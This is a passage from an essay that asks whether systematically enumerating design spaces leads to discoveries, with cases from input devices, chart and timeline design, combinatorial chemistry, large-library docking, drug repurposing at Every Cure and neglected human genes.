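where bandwidth, in bits per second, measures how quickly a person can point with a given device. The researchers assumed that the performance of many devices depends mostly on the muscles that move them. A mouse relies heavily on the arm and shoulder, and earlier measurements gave it 10.4 bits per second. A headmouse has sensors worn like earphones, and the user steers the cursor by turning the head. The neck muscles manage only about 4.2 bits per second.

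The table shows the resulting times for text editing, in milliseconds, for targets 9.7 centimetres from the cursor. The last column is a forecast for an ideal device operated by the fingers.

| Target | Difficulty (bits) | Mouse | Headmouse | Fingers (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 1.18 | 113 | 280 | 30 |
| Word | 2.24 | 220 | 540 | 56 |
| Single character | 4.59 | 440 | 1,100 | 115 |
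| Full stop | 7.14 | 690 | 1,710 | 179 |

Pointing at a word with a headmouse therefore takes longer than pointing at a single letter with a mouse. A better sensor would not help, because the neck limits the speed. One member of the laboratory refused to believe this and thought the difference was due to practice. He edited text with a headmouse for eight hours, which left him unable to move his neck for three days, but the difference remained.

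The calculation was rough. Card and colleagues set the starting delay in each experiment to zero and added 2 bits per second to some of the older measurements to make the tasks comparable. In the 1990 version they had assumed 5 bits per second for the neck. The measured value that replaced it was a little lower, but the gap between neck and arm was so large that the conclusion stayed the same.

Whether a device was good enough also depended on the task. The headmouse is precise enough for looking around a three-dimensional scene on the screen but too imprecise for picking out objects in it, so a designer could use it for looking around and another device for selecting objects. A grid with no parameter for the task would not show this difference.

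### The search for a better device

The last column of the table shows where Card and colleagues saw room for new devices. They estimated the bandwidth of the fingers at 40 bits per second, almost four times that of the mouse. They didn't know whether anyone could build a device that achieved this, but called it "a region of promise". They also reported that one of them had used the analysis to design new devices.

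The estimate for the fingers came from a 1970s experiment and has not held up well. Balakrishnan and MacKenzie (1997) re-examined that experiment in *Performance Differences in the Fingers, Wrist, and Forearm in Computer Input Control* and found that it had only three participants, who moved small pegs under a microscope. The experimenters had fitted the line for the fingers to just three points. Participants could not make errors, since the clock ran until the peg was in its hole, and the experiment did not control which part of the limb they used.

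Balakrishnan and MacKenzie then ran their own test with ten volunteers and 45,000 trials. In one condition, the volunteers wore a thimble with a sensor on the index finger. In others, splints held the fingers or wrist still so that only the wrist or forearm could move the cursor. The volunteers also used a pen, moving the wrist in one condition and only the thumb and index finger in another.

The index finger alone reached about 3.0 bits per second, the wrist and forearm about 4.1 each, and the thumb and index finger together about 4.5. The old ranking was therefore partly right, but the thumb and index finger were only about a tenth faster than the wrist or forearm, far less than the fourfold gain that had made this region look promising. The test was biased against the index finger, which moved only sideways and through a small angle that suits the forearm better. The test rules out the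 idea that using the fingers is enough to make any device much faster, but some other finger movement might still do well.

Some later devices did benefit from using the fingers. *The GlobeFish and the GlobeMouse* (Froehlich, Hochstrate and colleagues, 2006) describes controllers for three-dimensional graphics in which the fingertips roll a ball to turn an object and push the ball to move it. Sixteen people used them to fit one shape onto another and performed more than 20 percent better than with the SpaceMouse, a commercial controller. The data suggested that most of the gain came from the freely turning ball. The experiment did not include an ordinary mouse, so it showed an advantage only over another specialist device on a specialist task.

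Fingers did take over much of everyday computing, through touchscreens and laptop touchpads. This does little to confirm the forecast, because the touchscreen was already on the market in 1990 and was part of the original comparison. It probably spread because a phone has no room for a mouse. Balakrishnan and MacKenzie expected the slow index finger to hold touchpads back, but manufacturers put them in laptops anyway. The desk-space figures, which gave the on-screen touch pad a footprint of zero, were a better guide to the market than the speed estimate.

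### A grammar for charts

Jock Mackinlay, one of the three researchers at Xerox, had earlier written a program that designed charts in much the same way. According to Card and colleagues, he formalised the French cartographer Jacques Bertin's analysis of graphics and used it to generate charts of statistical data automatically. The program then used two tests to choose among them. A chart is expressive if it conveys all the intended facts and no others. Bars in an arbitrary order can fail this test, because viewers may see a ranking that the data do not contain. A chart is effective if people can read it quickly and accurately. To judge effectiveness, Mackinlay relied on experiments about human perception.

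Leland Wilkinson's *The Grammar of Graphics* (1999) gave the field a more general set of parts. Wilkinson built each chart from separate choices about the data, any statistical summary, the scales, the coordinate system, the marks (points, lines or bars) and the visible properties of those marks, such as colour and size. Most software instead offered a menu of chart types, such as bar, line and pie. In Wilkinson's system, familiar types can differ by only a few choices. A single horizontal stacked bar becomes a pie chart if the designer bends the horizontal axis into a circle, and changing another part may give a chart that has no name. Many programmers adopted the idea, most visibly in ggplot2, Hadley Wickham's charting package for the programming language R.

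A grammar of this kind can generate a huge number of charts, and most of them are bad. Draco, a system that Dominik Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2018, chooses among them with two sorts of rule. Hard constraints exclude a chart altogether, for example because it uses shape to show a continuous quantity. Soft constraints express preferences, and each has a weight. The cost of a chart is

cost = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

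where nᵢ is the number of times the chart breaks soft constraint i, and wᵢ is the weight of that constraint. Suppose that one chart breaks a rule of weight 3 once and another breaks a rule of weight 1 twice. Their costs are 3 and 2, so the second is better. A solver, a program that searches for combinations that satisfy a set of rules, finds the charts with the lowest cost without anyone having to look at the rest.

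Moritz and colleagues learned the weights from pairs of charts that earlier experiments had ranked by how well people read them. Draco 2, which followed in 2023, made it easier for other researchers to add their own rules. Such a system is probably more useful for avoiding poor charts than for discovering original ones, because it can score a design only by existing rules, with weights learned from charts that people have already tested. An unusual design may have a strength that none of the rules cover.

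### A hundred kinds of timeline

Timelines are the best case for checking what enumeration adds, because one group counted both the combinations that people had used and the ones that they had not. Brehmer, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Timelines Revisited*, collected 145 timelines and timeline tools, some of them centuries old, and worked out three parameters that describe them all:

- Representation, or the shape of time on the page, can be a straight line, a circle, a spiral, a calendar grid or an arbitrary path.
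- Scale can follow real dates, count from a shared starting event, be logarithmic, show only the order of events, or show the order together with the time between them.
- Layout can be a single timeline, one timeline for each category, one timeline cut into periods such as decades, or both divisions at once.

The three parameters make 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. The researchers then gathered another 118 examples, which fitted the same parameters. This was a sensible check, because a scheme that describes only the examples it came from is of little use for finding gaps.

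The 263 examples covered 24 of the 100 combinations. The most common, with 80 examples, was a straight line with real dates and separate categories, much like the chart of famous lives that Joseph Priestley published in 1765. The researchers checked whether each of the 100 designs would serve a purpose in telling a story, be readable to an audience, and work for different sets of data. Twenty designs passed, of which 18 were among the 24 already in use and two were new.

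Seventy-five percent of the occupied cells passed, compared with less than 3 percent of the empty ones (2 of 76). After two and a half centuries of drawing timelines, designers had found most of the combinations that work, so an empty cell was a reason to doubt that its combination would work.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers did not reject all the other empty cells. Some duplicated a design elsewhere in the grid. For example, dividing a timeline into decades makes no sense if its scale ignores dates, but the designer could treat the decades as ordinary categories instead. Brehmer and colleagues left other cells open for future research, including a spiral with real dates, for which nobody had a general way of drawing overlapping events. The survey may also have missed existing examples of the two "new" designs. The researchers judged the designs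 by analysis and by building them, but did not measure how well viewers understood them.

Both new designs are circular. One divides a timeline of severe hurricanes from 1960 to 2010 into a ring for each decade, so that viewers can compare when storms recur. The other draws the daily routines of famous artists and writers as small rings that show the order of their activities but not how long each lasted. A straight version of the second would be easier to read accurately. The researchers kept some less accurate designs because a storyteller may want to show an attractive picture before a precise one.

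### Whether people used the new timelines

The group turned all 20 designs into a free tool, Timeline Storyteller, which Microsoft released in 2017. Brehmer, Lee and colleagues confirm in *Timeline Storyteller* (2019) that the tool's design follows the three-parameter scheme. Colorado State University's *Microsoft Timeline Storyteller One Pager* (2023) explains how to install it, so some people were still using it years later.

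The tool therefore found some users, but a conventional one had become popular well before it. TimelineJS, which lays events along a straight line in date order, had reached 250,000 deployments by November 2013, according to Knight Lab's *TimelineJS passes 31 million pageviews, 250k deployments* (2013).

Even if many people used Timeline Storyteller, that would not show how often they picked the two new designs. In *Considerations for Interactive & Expressive Information Design Tools* (Brehmer, 2019), Matthew Brehmer, who led the project, explained that a laboratory test of speed and errors seemed inappropriate, and that he wanted to know what people made with their own data and whether it reflected the range of the design space. Unlike most people who list neglected designs, he spent two years encouraging others to use them, through talks, demonstrations and tutorials, because the tool needed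 users before he could study its use.

### Tree diagrams

In 2011 Hans-Jörg Schulz and colleagues took a similar approach to diagrams of hierarchies, such as the folders on a disk or the branches of a family. They surveyed diagrams that show the hierarchy without connecting lines, for instance by placing small boxes inside larger ones. *The Design Space of Implicit Hierarchy Visualization* uses four parameters: whether the diagram has two or three dimensions, how it shows the link between parent and child, what shape stands for each item, and how the items share the space. They then looked at unexplored regions of the design space and wrote software that could draw diagrams from any permitted combination of parameters.

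GoTree, a grammar that Guozheng Li and colleagues published in 2020, also covers diagrams with connecting lines. A user specifies the visual elements, the layout and the coordinate system, and an accompanying tool draws the result. The gallery of examples includes known diagrams, hybrids of known ones, and some new ones, none of which has become widely known among chart designers.

The most successful diagram of this family is the treemap, which divides a rectangle into smaller rectangles. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, devised it around 1990 to see what was filling up a hard disk, with the area of each rectangle proportional to the size of a file. Schulz's parameters describe the treemap well, but Shneiderman did not need them to invent it.

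### What makes a candidate easy to judge

Two conditions help in these fields, and they don't always occur together. The first is that trying a candidate takes almost no effort. Once Brehmer and colleagues had written their software, they could draw any of the 20 timelines in moments, and they tested the designs on 28 datasets. The second is independent knowledge of what works, from experiments done for reasons other than defending the new design. In the yield formula, this knowledge lowers f, the chance of picking an unproductive cell by mistake.

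Charts are easy to produce, and there are measures of what makes one good. Anyone can draw 230 Palladian plans too, but nobody has measured what makes a villa good. Input devices have measures of quality, but testing them fully means building hardware. Froehlich and colleagues built a controller with three nested frames, which needed more precise manufacturing than they could manage, and the frames began to stick during the experiment. For a device like this, researchers can save a lot of work by using an afternoon's calculation to rule out a bad idea.

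If the independent knowledge is wrong, it can mislead, as it did with the fingers. One doubtful number, from an experiment in which three people moved pegs, made a whole region of the design space look four times better than the mouse. A more complete table of devices could not have revealed the error, and correcting it took new measurements. The conclusion about the headmouse was safer, because a moderate error in the figure for the neck would still have left the device well behind the mouse.

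Even good knowledge of perception covers only part of what makes a design succeed. A designer can learn from an experiment that people read a straight timeline more accurately than a spiral one, but not whether anyone needs another timeline.

### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
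|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished Palladian layouts | Yes | Yes, on paper | Researchers studied them, but there is no known building | Yes |
| Fast device for the fingers | Yes, as a region | Yes, experiments and prototypes | Not as a replacement for the mouse | In part, since others were also studying the fingers |
| Two circular timelines | Yes, as far as the survey shows | Yes, in a free tool | Some people used the tool, but how many chose these two is unknown | Yes |
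| New tree diagrams | Yes | Yes, in research software | No known wide use | Yes |
| Treemap | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Enumeration does much better here on the first and last questions than it did with Zwicky, because these researchers published their parameters along with the new designs. The third question is now the hard one. Wilkinson's grammar itself was the most widely adopted product, and people use it mainly to make charts they already wanted.

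## Enumerating molecules and drug-disease pairs

Brehmer and colleagues could judge all 100 of their timeline designs by hand, but drug researchers work through thousands to billions of candidates and expect nearly all of them to fail. Since the 1990s they have enumerated molecules that chemists can make in bulk, molecules that exist only in a computer, and pairings of existing drugs with diseases. A "hit" is a compound that shows some activity in a first test, and a "lead" is a hit good enough to develop further.

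### Combinatorial chemistry

A combinatorial library is a morphological box of real substances. Chemists choose a core molecule with several attachment points. These points are the parameters, and the building blocks that fit each point are its values. Three points with 20 building blocks each give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds.

Chemists can make all 8,000 three-block compounds from a set of 20 building blocks with 60 reactions instead of 8,000 separate experiments. They divide a batch of tiny plastic beads among 20 vessels, attach a different building block in each vessel, then mix all the beads together and divide them again. After three rounds, the beads carry every compound, with one kind on each bead. With 100 building blocks, 300 reactions make a million compounds.

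In the 1990s drug companies combined this chemistry with robots that could test large numbers of compounds. Many closed their programmes for finding drugs in plants, fungi and bacteria. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* explains that the companies thought natural extracts kept yielding compounds they already had and natural molecules were too complex to make economically.

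Very few approved drugs began in a combinatorial library. Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, classified the origins of 1,881 drugs that regulators around the world approved between January 1981 and September 2019. They found at most three that began this way: the cancer drug sorafenib, ataluren, and the cancer drug vemurafenib, whose developers built it up from small fragments. In the abstract, they count only two, call one of those "a little speculative", and list vemurafenib separately. Both counts are between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of approvals.

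Nobody knows how many compounds the companies made and tested, so that figure isn't a yield. The total also includes vaccines and large proteins, which this kind of chemistry was never meant to produce. Newman and Cragg, who argue for more research on natural products, counted only drugs whose original structure came from a library. They consider combinatorial chemistry the best method for improving a structure already known to be active.

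The method therefore worked much better near a known success than across the whole box. One reason was the choice of building blocks. According to *High-Throughput Mining of Novel Compounds from Known Microbes*, chemists struggled to get the varied skeletons of natural products, and their good behaviour in the body, from cheap, readily available ingredients. A library could hold a million compounds and still cover only a narrow range of shapes. Newman and Cragg report that chemists have since moved to focused libraries of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, many with features taken from natural molecules.

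### Seventy screens for new antibiotics

In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, which gave drug companies a list of every protein that a new antibiotic might attack. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was one of several that returned to antibiotics as a result. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) reports that the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years.

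According to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, GSK showed that bacteria could not live without 160 of the genes, and tested its collection of compounds against the products of 70 of them. Sixteen of the 70 screening campaigns produced hits, and five produced leads. Slides from a talk at the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014) compare this 7 percent success rate with an industry average of 80 percent for all kinds of disease. Pfizer had done no better, with four leads from 62 campaigns.

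According to the slides, good targets are plentiful and good leads are hard to find, so the list of genes was not the main problem. GSK had enumerated one parameter, the target, very thoroughly, but every campaign used the same collection of compounds. If that collection lacked molecules that could get into bacteria, all 70 campaigns had the same flaw, much as one mistaken assumption had produced five of Mendeleev's false gaps.

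A later review, *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery*, suggests that this is roughly what went wrong in such screens. They tended to favour greasy compounds that bound tightly to an isolated protein, and researchers had trouble making those compounds work on whole cells. Returning to natural products is also difficult. The review estimates that finding one new antibacterial natural product now requires screening about ten million bacterial species, because most searches rediscover common ones.

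### A list of every small molecule

In 2012, Lars Ruddigkeit and colleagues at the University of Bern tried to list every stable organic molecule up to a certain size, whether or not anyone had the ingredients to make it. Their database, GDB-17, contains 166.4 billion molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and the halogens, not counting hydrogen.

Because molecules differ in size and shape, the chemists built the database from a grammar, a set of rules for constructing molecules, rather than a grid. A program first drew every pattern of up to 17 points joined by lines, with points for atoms and lines for bonds. The chemists discarded patterns that would bend the bonds too far, such as tangles of small rings. They treated the rest as carbon skeletons and turned some single bonds into double or triple ones. Next they replaced carbon atoms with nitrogen or oxygen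 and threw out unstable or highly reactive molecules. Finally, they added sulphur and the halogens by substituting them for certain other groups.

For example, a chain of three points is propane if all three are carbons, and propene if one of the bonds is then made double. Replacing an end carbon of propane with oxygen gives ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and replacing the middle carbon gives dimethyl ether, a gas. Replacing both end carbons gives methanediol, which is the kind of molecule that the filters remove because it easily breaks down into formaldehyde and water.

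Even 166 billion molecules are a tiny part of what is possible. *A Review on Parallel Virtual Screening Softwares for High-Performance Computers* cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ carbon-based compounds with a molecular mass below 500, a range that includes most drugs taken as pills. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The limit of 17 atoms made a complete list feasible. It includes aspirin, which has 13 atoms, but excludes sorafenib, which has 32.

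GDB-17 also doesn't include instructions for making its molecules. A molecule can pass every stability filter and still take months to synthesise, so chemists have made only a tiny share of the list. The most widely used product of GDB-17 may be QM9, a set of about 134,000 of its smallest molecules with calculated properties. Researchers use QM9 to test machine-learning methods.

### Docking molecules that nobody has made yet

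Commercial "make-on-demand" libraries trade completeness for molecules that a supplier can probably deliver. A company such as Enamine lists the products it expects to get by applying known reactions to ingredients it can obtain. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes one library of 170 million molecules based on 130 reactions. Customers can usually have a molecule made within weeks.

The customer uses docking to help choose molecules. A docking program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein, tries each molecule in many positions in one of the protein's pockets, and scores the fit. The score is a rough guess, so chemists order only some of the best-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory.

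Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, have repeated this exercise with larger and larger libraries on one target, AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, Lyu and colleagues tested 44 of the best-scoring molecules from a library of 99 million. Five of them (11.4 percent) inhibited the enzyme. The chemists improved one of the five until it worked at a concentration of 77 nanomolar, making it one of the most potent known inhibitors of its type.

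In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), Liu and colleagues docked 1.7 billion molecules against the same enzyme and tested 1,521. The blogger medchemash reports in *Virtual screening. Validated* that 290 of the 1,296 well-behaved compounds from the top 1 percent of scores were inhibitors, a hit rate of 22.4 percent.

The second campaign therefore found 58 times as many inhibitors as the first. Most of the increase came from testing about 29 times as many compounds, since the hit rate only doubled. The doubling is also uncertain, because with five hits among 44 compounds, the true rate for the smaller library could plausibly be from about 4 to 25 percent. Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their results and found that the hit rate stabilized only when a sample had several hundred compounds. Many published screens have tested a few dozen,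 so their hit rates are weak evidence of how good the method was.

Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, moved on to a library of 13.2 billion molecules. They report hit rates of 2, 25 and 37 percent for the three successive libraries. Their definition of a hit must differ from the earlier one, and the 2 percent is only one compound out of 44, so the rise from 2 to 25 percent deserves little weight.

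Their comparison of equal samples is better evidence. They took 187 tested compounds from each of the two larger libraries and counted the inhibitors that worked at concentrations below 13 micromolar (a lower concentration means a more potent compound). They found 11 in the sample from the library of 1.7 billion and 27 in the sample from the library of 13.2 billion. The best compound from the smaller library worked at 860 nanomolar, and the best from the larger one at 220. An almost eightfold increase in library size gave about two and a half times as many good hits and a best hit about four times as potent.

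### Why a bigger library helped

According to the yield formula, a bigger grid should not raise the yield if its cells are no better than before. The docking results are consistent with this, because the researchers selected more strictly as the libraries grew. Taking the top-ranked 1 in 250,000 gives about 400 molecules from a library of 99 million, 6,800 from one of 1.7 billion, and 53,000 from one of 13.2 billion. Someone who wants a few hundred compounds can therefore take them from much nearer the top of the ranking in a larger library, which lowers f, the chance of picking a dud.

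This works only if the ranking correlates with activity, as it does for AmpC. Liu and colleagues found that hit rates and potency improved steadily with the docking score. If the score had been unrelated to activity, screening larger libraries would not have improved the results.

Being more selective also stops helping past a certain point. Mailhot and colleagues say that hit rates are best at about the top one in 100,000, and that beyond the top one in a million they start to see molecules that score well only because of errors in the scoring. A larger library also contains more of these molecules. To avoid them, chemists still inspect the proposed fits by eye before ordering anything.

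Computing time is the other constraint. Docking takes about 30 seconds of processor time per molecule, so 13.2 billion molecules would occupy 5,000 processors for two and a half years. Mailhot and colleagues wrote a program, ChemSTEP, that docks a random sample, picks a varied set of high scorers, searches the library for similar molecules, docks those, and repeats the cycle. It found 80 percent of the library's high scorers after docking about 0.15 percent of the library beyond the initial sample. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens*, Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on docking results for a million compounds to pick promising ones out of billions.

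Both shortcuts rely on patterns in what researchers have already docked. ChemSTEP depends on similar molecules behaving similarly, so it could miss a good molecule with no high-scoring relatives. It has had only one test of this size, on AmpC, an enzyme the laboratory has studied for decades. To make that test manageable, the researchers docked only the 360 million negatively charged molecules in the library, because nearly all known AmpC inhibitors are negatively charged. They expect docking to do worse on proteins without a well-formed pocket.

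### Every drug against every disease

David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly died five times of Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. After studying his own blood, he tried sirolimus, a kidney-transplant drug that nobody had used for his disease. He has been in remission for more than 11 years. In 2022 he co-founded the nonprofit Every Cure to look for other overlooked uses of existing drugs.

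Researchers in this field usually start from one disease and look for drugs, or from one drug and look for diseases. Every Cure instead scores every pairing of about 4,000 drugs with 18,000 diseases, roughly 75 million pairs in all. 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* still gave those figures in July 2026. In *Every Cure turning old drugs into new hope*, Fajgenbaum says that scoring every pair takes about 17 hours, down from roughly 100 days at the start. The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, funds the project, which is called *MATRIX*.

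The scores come from a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs, diseases, genes and proteins. Some of the links between drugs and diseases mark known treatments. As Every Cure's *Unlocking Cures for Those Who Need Them Most* explains, a machine-learning model learns which patterns of connections surround these treatments, looks for similar patterns around every other pair, and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. Like the chart program Draco, it rates new combinations by how closely they resemble past successes, so a treatment that works in a way nobody has recorded would score badly.

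A medical team then reviews more than 1,000 pairs a month and feeds its verdicts back into the model. The team considers whether a treatment is likely to work, how much it would help patients, and whether anyone could realistically carry it through. Penn Medicine's *Repurposing Impact Project*, a related triage system, scores pairs for patient impact, biological plausibility and cost-effectiveness. Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that few pairs survived the first year or so.

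| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 75 million | |
| Assessed | about 8,000 | 0.01% |
| Medical review | 99 | 1.2% |
| Detailed review | 16 | 16% |
| Endorsed by scientific advisers | 11 | 69% |
| Active programmes | 9 | 82% |

At 1,000 pairs a month, the team would need more than 6,000 years to review every pair, so which pairs it reviews depends almost entirely on the scores. The nine programmes are the pairs that Every Cure picked for follow-up, and their yield will depend on how many of the treatments turn out to work.

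### What has reached patients

The nine programmes range from laboratory studies to treatments that doctors already give. Every Cure is studying whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, can stop cancers from returning if surgeons inject it around the tumour. It is also working on folinic acid for cerebral folate deficiency, in which too little of the vitamin folate reaches the brain, and on the drug DFMO for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder. Other pairs include a beta blocker for a neurodegenerative disease and an injectable drug for major depression.

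At least three of these ideas are older than the matrix. Doctors were giving folinic acid for cerebral folate deficiency in the early 2000s, and a team in Michigan used DFMO to treat a child with Bachmann-Bupp syndrome in 2019. In 2023 an Indian trial with about 1,600 women reported that lidocaine injections before breast cancer surgery improved survival. Every Cure says that it takes suggestions from doctors and patients as well as from the model, and it has a category, "Unsung Heroes", for treatments that have been shown to work but that few doctors use.

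Such cells are neglected but not empty. According to Every Cure, about 80 percent of approved drugs are off patent, so no company stands to earn much by proving that one of them treats another disease. A systematic search can still help by bringing a known treatment to the attention of an organisation willing to pay for the next study, but this is different from discovering the treatment.

The most moving stories in the annual report did not come from the matrix either. Fajgenbaum's uncle Michael had a rare cancer of the blood vessels and three months to live when Fajgenbaum found a little-noticed 2013 paper that pointed to the drug pembrolizumab. Nine years later Michael was free of cancer. A teenager named Kaila recovered from Castleman disease on ruxolitinib after a new laboratory finding. In both cases someone was searching for a treatment for a particular patient, and Every Cure distinguishes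 this from its systematic approach.

The clearest evidence for the scores comes from adalimumab, an arthritis drug. It ranked first when Fajgenbaum's team scored about 4,000 existing medicines as treatments for Castleman disease. In 2025 the team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that a man with the disease, who had run out of other options, went into remission on the drug. The prediction succeeded, but in only one patient, and for a disease that Fajgenbaum knows better than almost anyone.

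### Why a very low yield can still pay

A search can afford a low yield if each test is cheap enough:

cost per success = cost per test ÷ yield

Suppose a test costs $1 and one candidate in 100,000 works. Each success then costs $100,000. If a test instead takes a year of work and costs $200,000, each success costs $20 million even if one candidate in 100 works, a yield a thousand times higher.

Drug researchers keep costs down by saving the expensive tests for the last few candidates. Docking the 360 million charged molecules in the 2026 AmpC campaign would cost about $120,000 at a hypothetical price of 4 cents per processor-hour. About 50,000 of them scored above the threshold. After removing poor fits and near-duplicates, the chemists ordered 303. Enamine made 241 of these, and 106 inhibited the enzyme at least weakly. These inhibitors were almost half of the molecules made and one in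 3.4 million of those docked.

The laboratory test was also quick. The researchers mixed each compound with the enzyme and a chemical that changes colour when the enzyme breaks it down, then measured the colour for 55 seconds. They added a detergent because some compounds clump together and give false positives. The test was the same for every compound, and the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea behind the molecule. Someone who has listed untried research methods has no comparable test, and may need months to learn whether even one of them is any good.

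### From a hit to a drug

The AmpC test also measures only a small part of what a drug must do in a patient. An inhibitor has to get into the bacteria, survive in the body, reach the infection at a high enough concentration and do no serious harm. Chemists usually have to modify a hit many times to achieve all this. According to *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions*, screening millions of compounds takes a few months, but making just a handful of variants of a hit can also take months, and a project may need thousands of them.

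Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that regulators approve only about 12 percent of the drug candidates that reach human trials. That rate has hardly changed in decades, and the industry spends some $140 billion a year on testing in people. Computers have made the start of drug development far faster, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, which was discovered by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. Regulators are due to decide on it in early 2027.

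The low cost of early tests can therefore mislead researchers. Scannell and Bosley found that making a test more predictive can be worth more than screening a far larger library.

A new use for an old drug skips part of this process. Doctors already know the drug's usual doses and side effects, and pharmacies stock it. Fajgenbaum estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and costs $1 billion. Someone still has to show that the old drug works for the new disease and persuade doctors to prescribe it, so Every Cure plans its own trials and is setting up a team to work with regulators, insurers and patient groups. Every Cure aims to bring treatments for 15 to 25 diseases to patients by 2030.

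### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs from combinatorial libraries | Yes, for two or three | Yes | Yes, as approved drugs | Yes, by Newman and Cragg's count |
| GSK's antibacterial leads | Yes, as targets on a list of genes | Yes, over seven years | Five leads from 70 campaigns | Yes |
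| GDB-17 | Yes, 166.4 billion molecules | On a minute share of them | Yes, mainly as data | Yes |
| AmpC inhibitors from docking | Yes | Yes, in several campaigns | In research, but not as a drug | Yes |
| Adalimumab for Castleman disease | Yes, according to Fajgenbaum's team | Yes | One reported patient | Probably |
| Lidocaine, folinic acid and DFMO | No | Yes | Yes, some doctors already gave them | No, but it may speed up their use |

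## Unstudied genes and proteins: what a complete list changed

Every Cure has to guess which of its 75 million drug-disease pairs are worth investigating. Biologists who study human genes have a shorter and more solid list. The draft human genome sequence of 2000 and the fuller version of 2003 showed that people have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Each is a real stretch of DNA, and most presumably do something, so an empty cell on this list is a gap in knowledge about a thing that exists, much like a missing element in the periodic table. Anyone can also count the papers published on each gene. If a complete list were enough to draw researchers to neglected topics, it should have done so here.

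### The same fifty kinases

In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), Isserlin, Bader and colleagues checked whether the focus of research had changed in the decade since the draft sequence. One of them, Aled Edwards, was the lead author of a shorter and better-known version in Nature, "Too many roads not taken". The group looked first at kinases, a family of 518 proteins that switch other proteins on or off and include many drug targets. They ranked the kinases by the number of papers about each up to 2002, when biologists published the full list, and then tracked later research on the top 50.

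Those 50 kinases, about a tenth of the family, accounted for 84 percent of the papers up to 2002, 77 percent from 2003 to 2008, and still 74 percent in 2009. The 300 least popular kinases shared 5 percent of the 2009 papers, so an average kinase in the top group got nearly 90 times as many papers that year as an average one in the bottom group.

Attention did shift, but slowly. The clearest exceptions were the kinases BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, which had few papers in 2002 and a great many by 2009. All three had been on the list with hundreds of others, and researchers turned to them after geneticists linked BRAF to cancer and the other two to Parkinson's disease.

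### Receptors with and without a chemical probe

Isserlin and colleagues thought that tools mattered even more than links to disease. Their best evidence comes from nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins, many of which turn genes on or off in response to hormones or similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what most of them did. Drug companies then tried to make a chemical probe for every one. A probe is a small molecule that switches a chosen protein on or off, letting biologists see what changes in a cell or an animal. The companies succeeded with only some of the receptors.

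By 2009 eight of the newcomers had become major research topics, and a high-quality probe was on sale for each. The 19 most studied receptors all had such a probe, compared with two of the other 29. Probes that worked badly in cells, or that their makers didn't sell, made little difference to how much a receptor was studied.

Isserlin and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate cause from correlation. Two facts support their view that probes drew researchers to receptors: interest in a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out, and the companies had tried the whole family instead of starting with the favourites. But a receptor that readily binds a small molecule is also a better drug prospect, which may be what attracted researchers. The probes also did not reduce the share of papers on the most studied receptors. The top six of 1999 had 71 percent of the papers that year and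 72 percent ten years later.

In *The protein bias*, an interview in The Scientist, Edwards explained why so few people make tools for unstudied proteins. Such tools have no commercial value, and scientists usually justify a project by the protein's importance, which nobody can show until somebody has studied it. He called this "certainly a circular argument".

### Predicting how much attention a gene gets

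The pattern extends well beyond two protein families. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes and trained a model to predict how many papers each gene had. For 12,948 genes, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of papers was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

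The model did almost as well with just 15 of the features, reaching a correlation of 0.61. These include the length of the gene, the amount of its protein in a standard line of laboratory cells, and the share of tissues in which its activity is detectable. Biologists had already suspected that each of the 15 made a gene easier or harder to study with older methods. Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. Research on human genes had largely followed earlier work on animals such as mice and flies.

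Importance also has some effect on which genes get studied. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damage, but the gap in attention was much wider. The model also predicted spending on each gene by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43.

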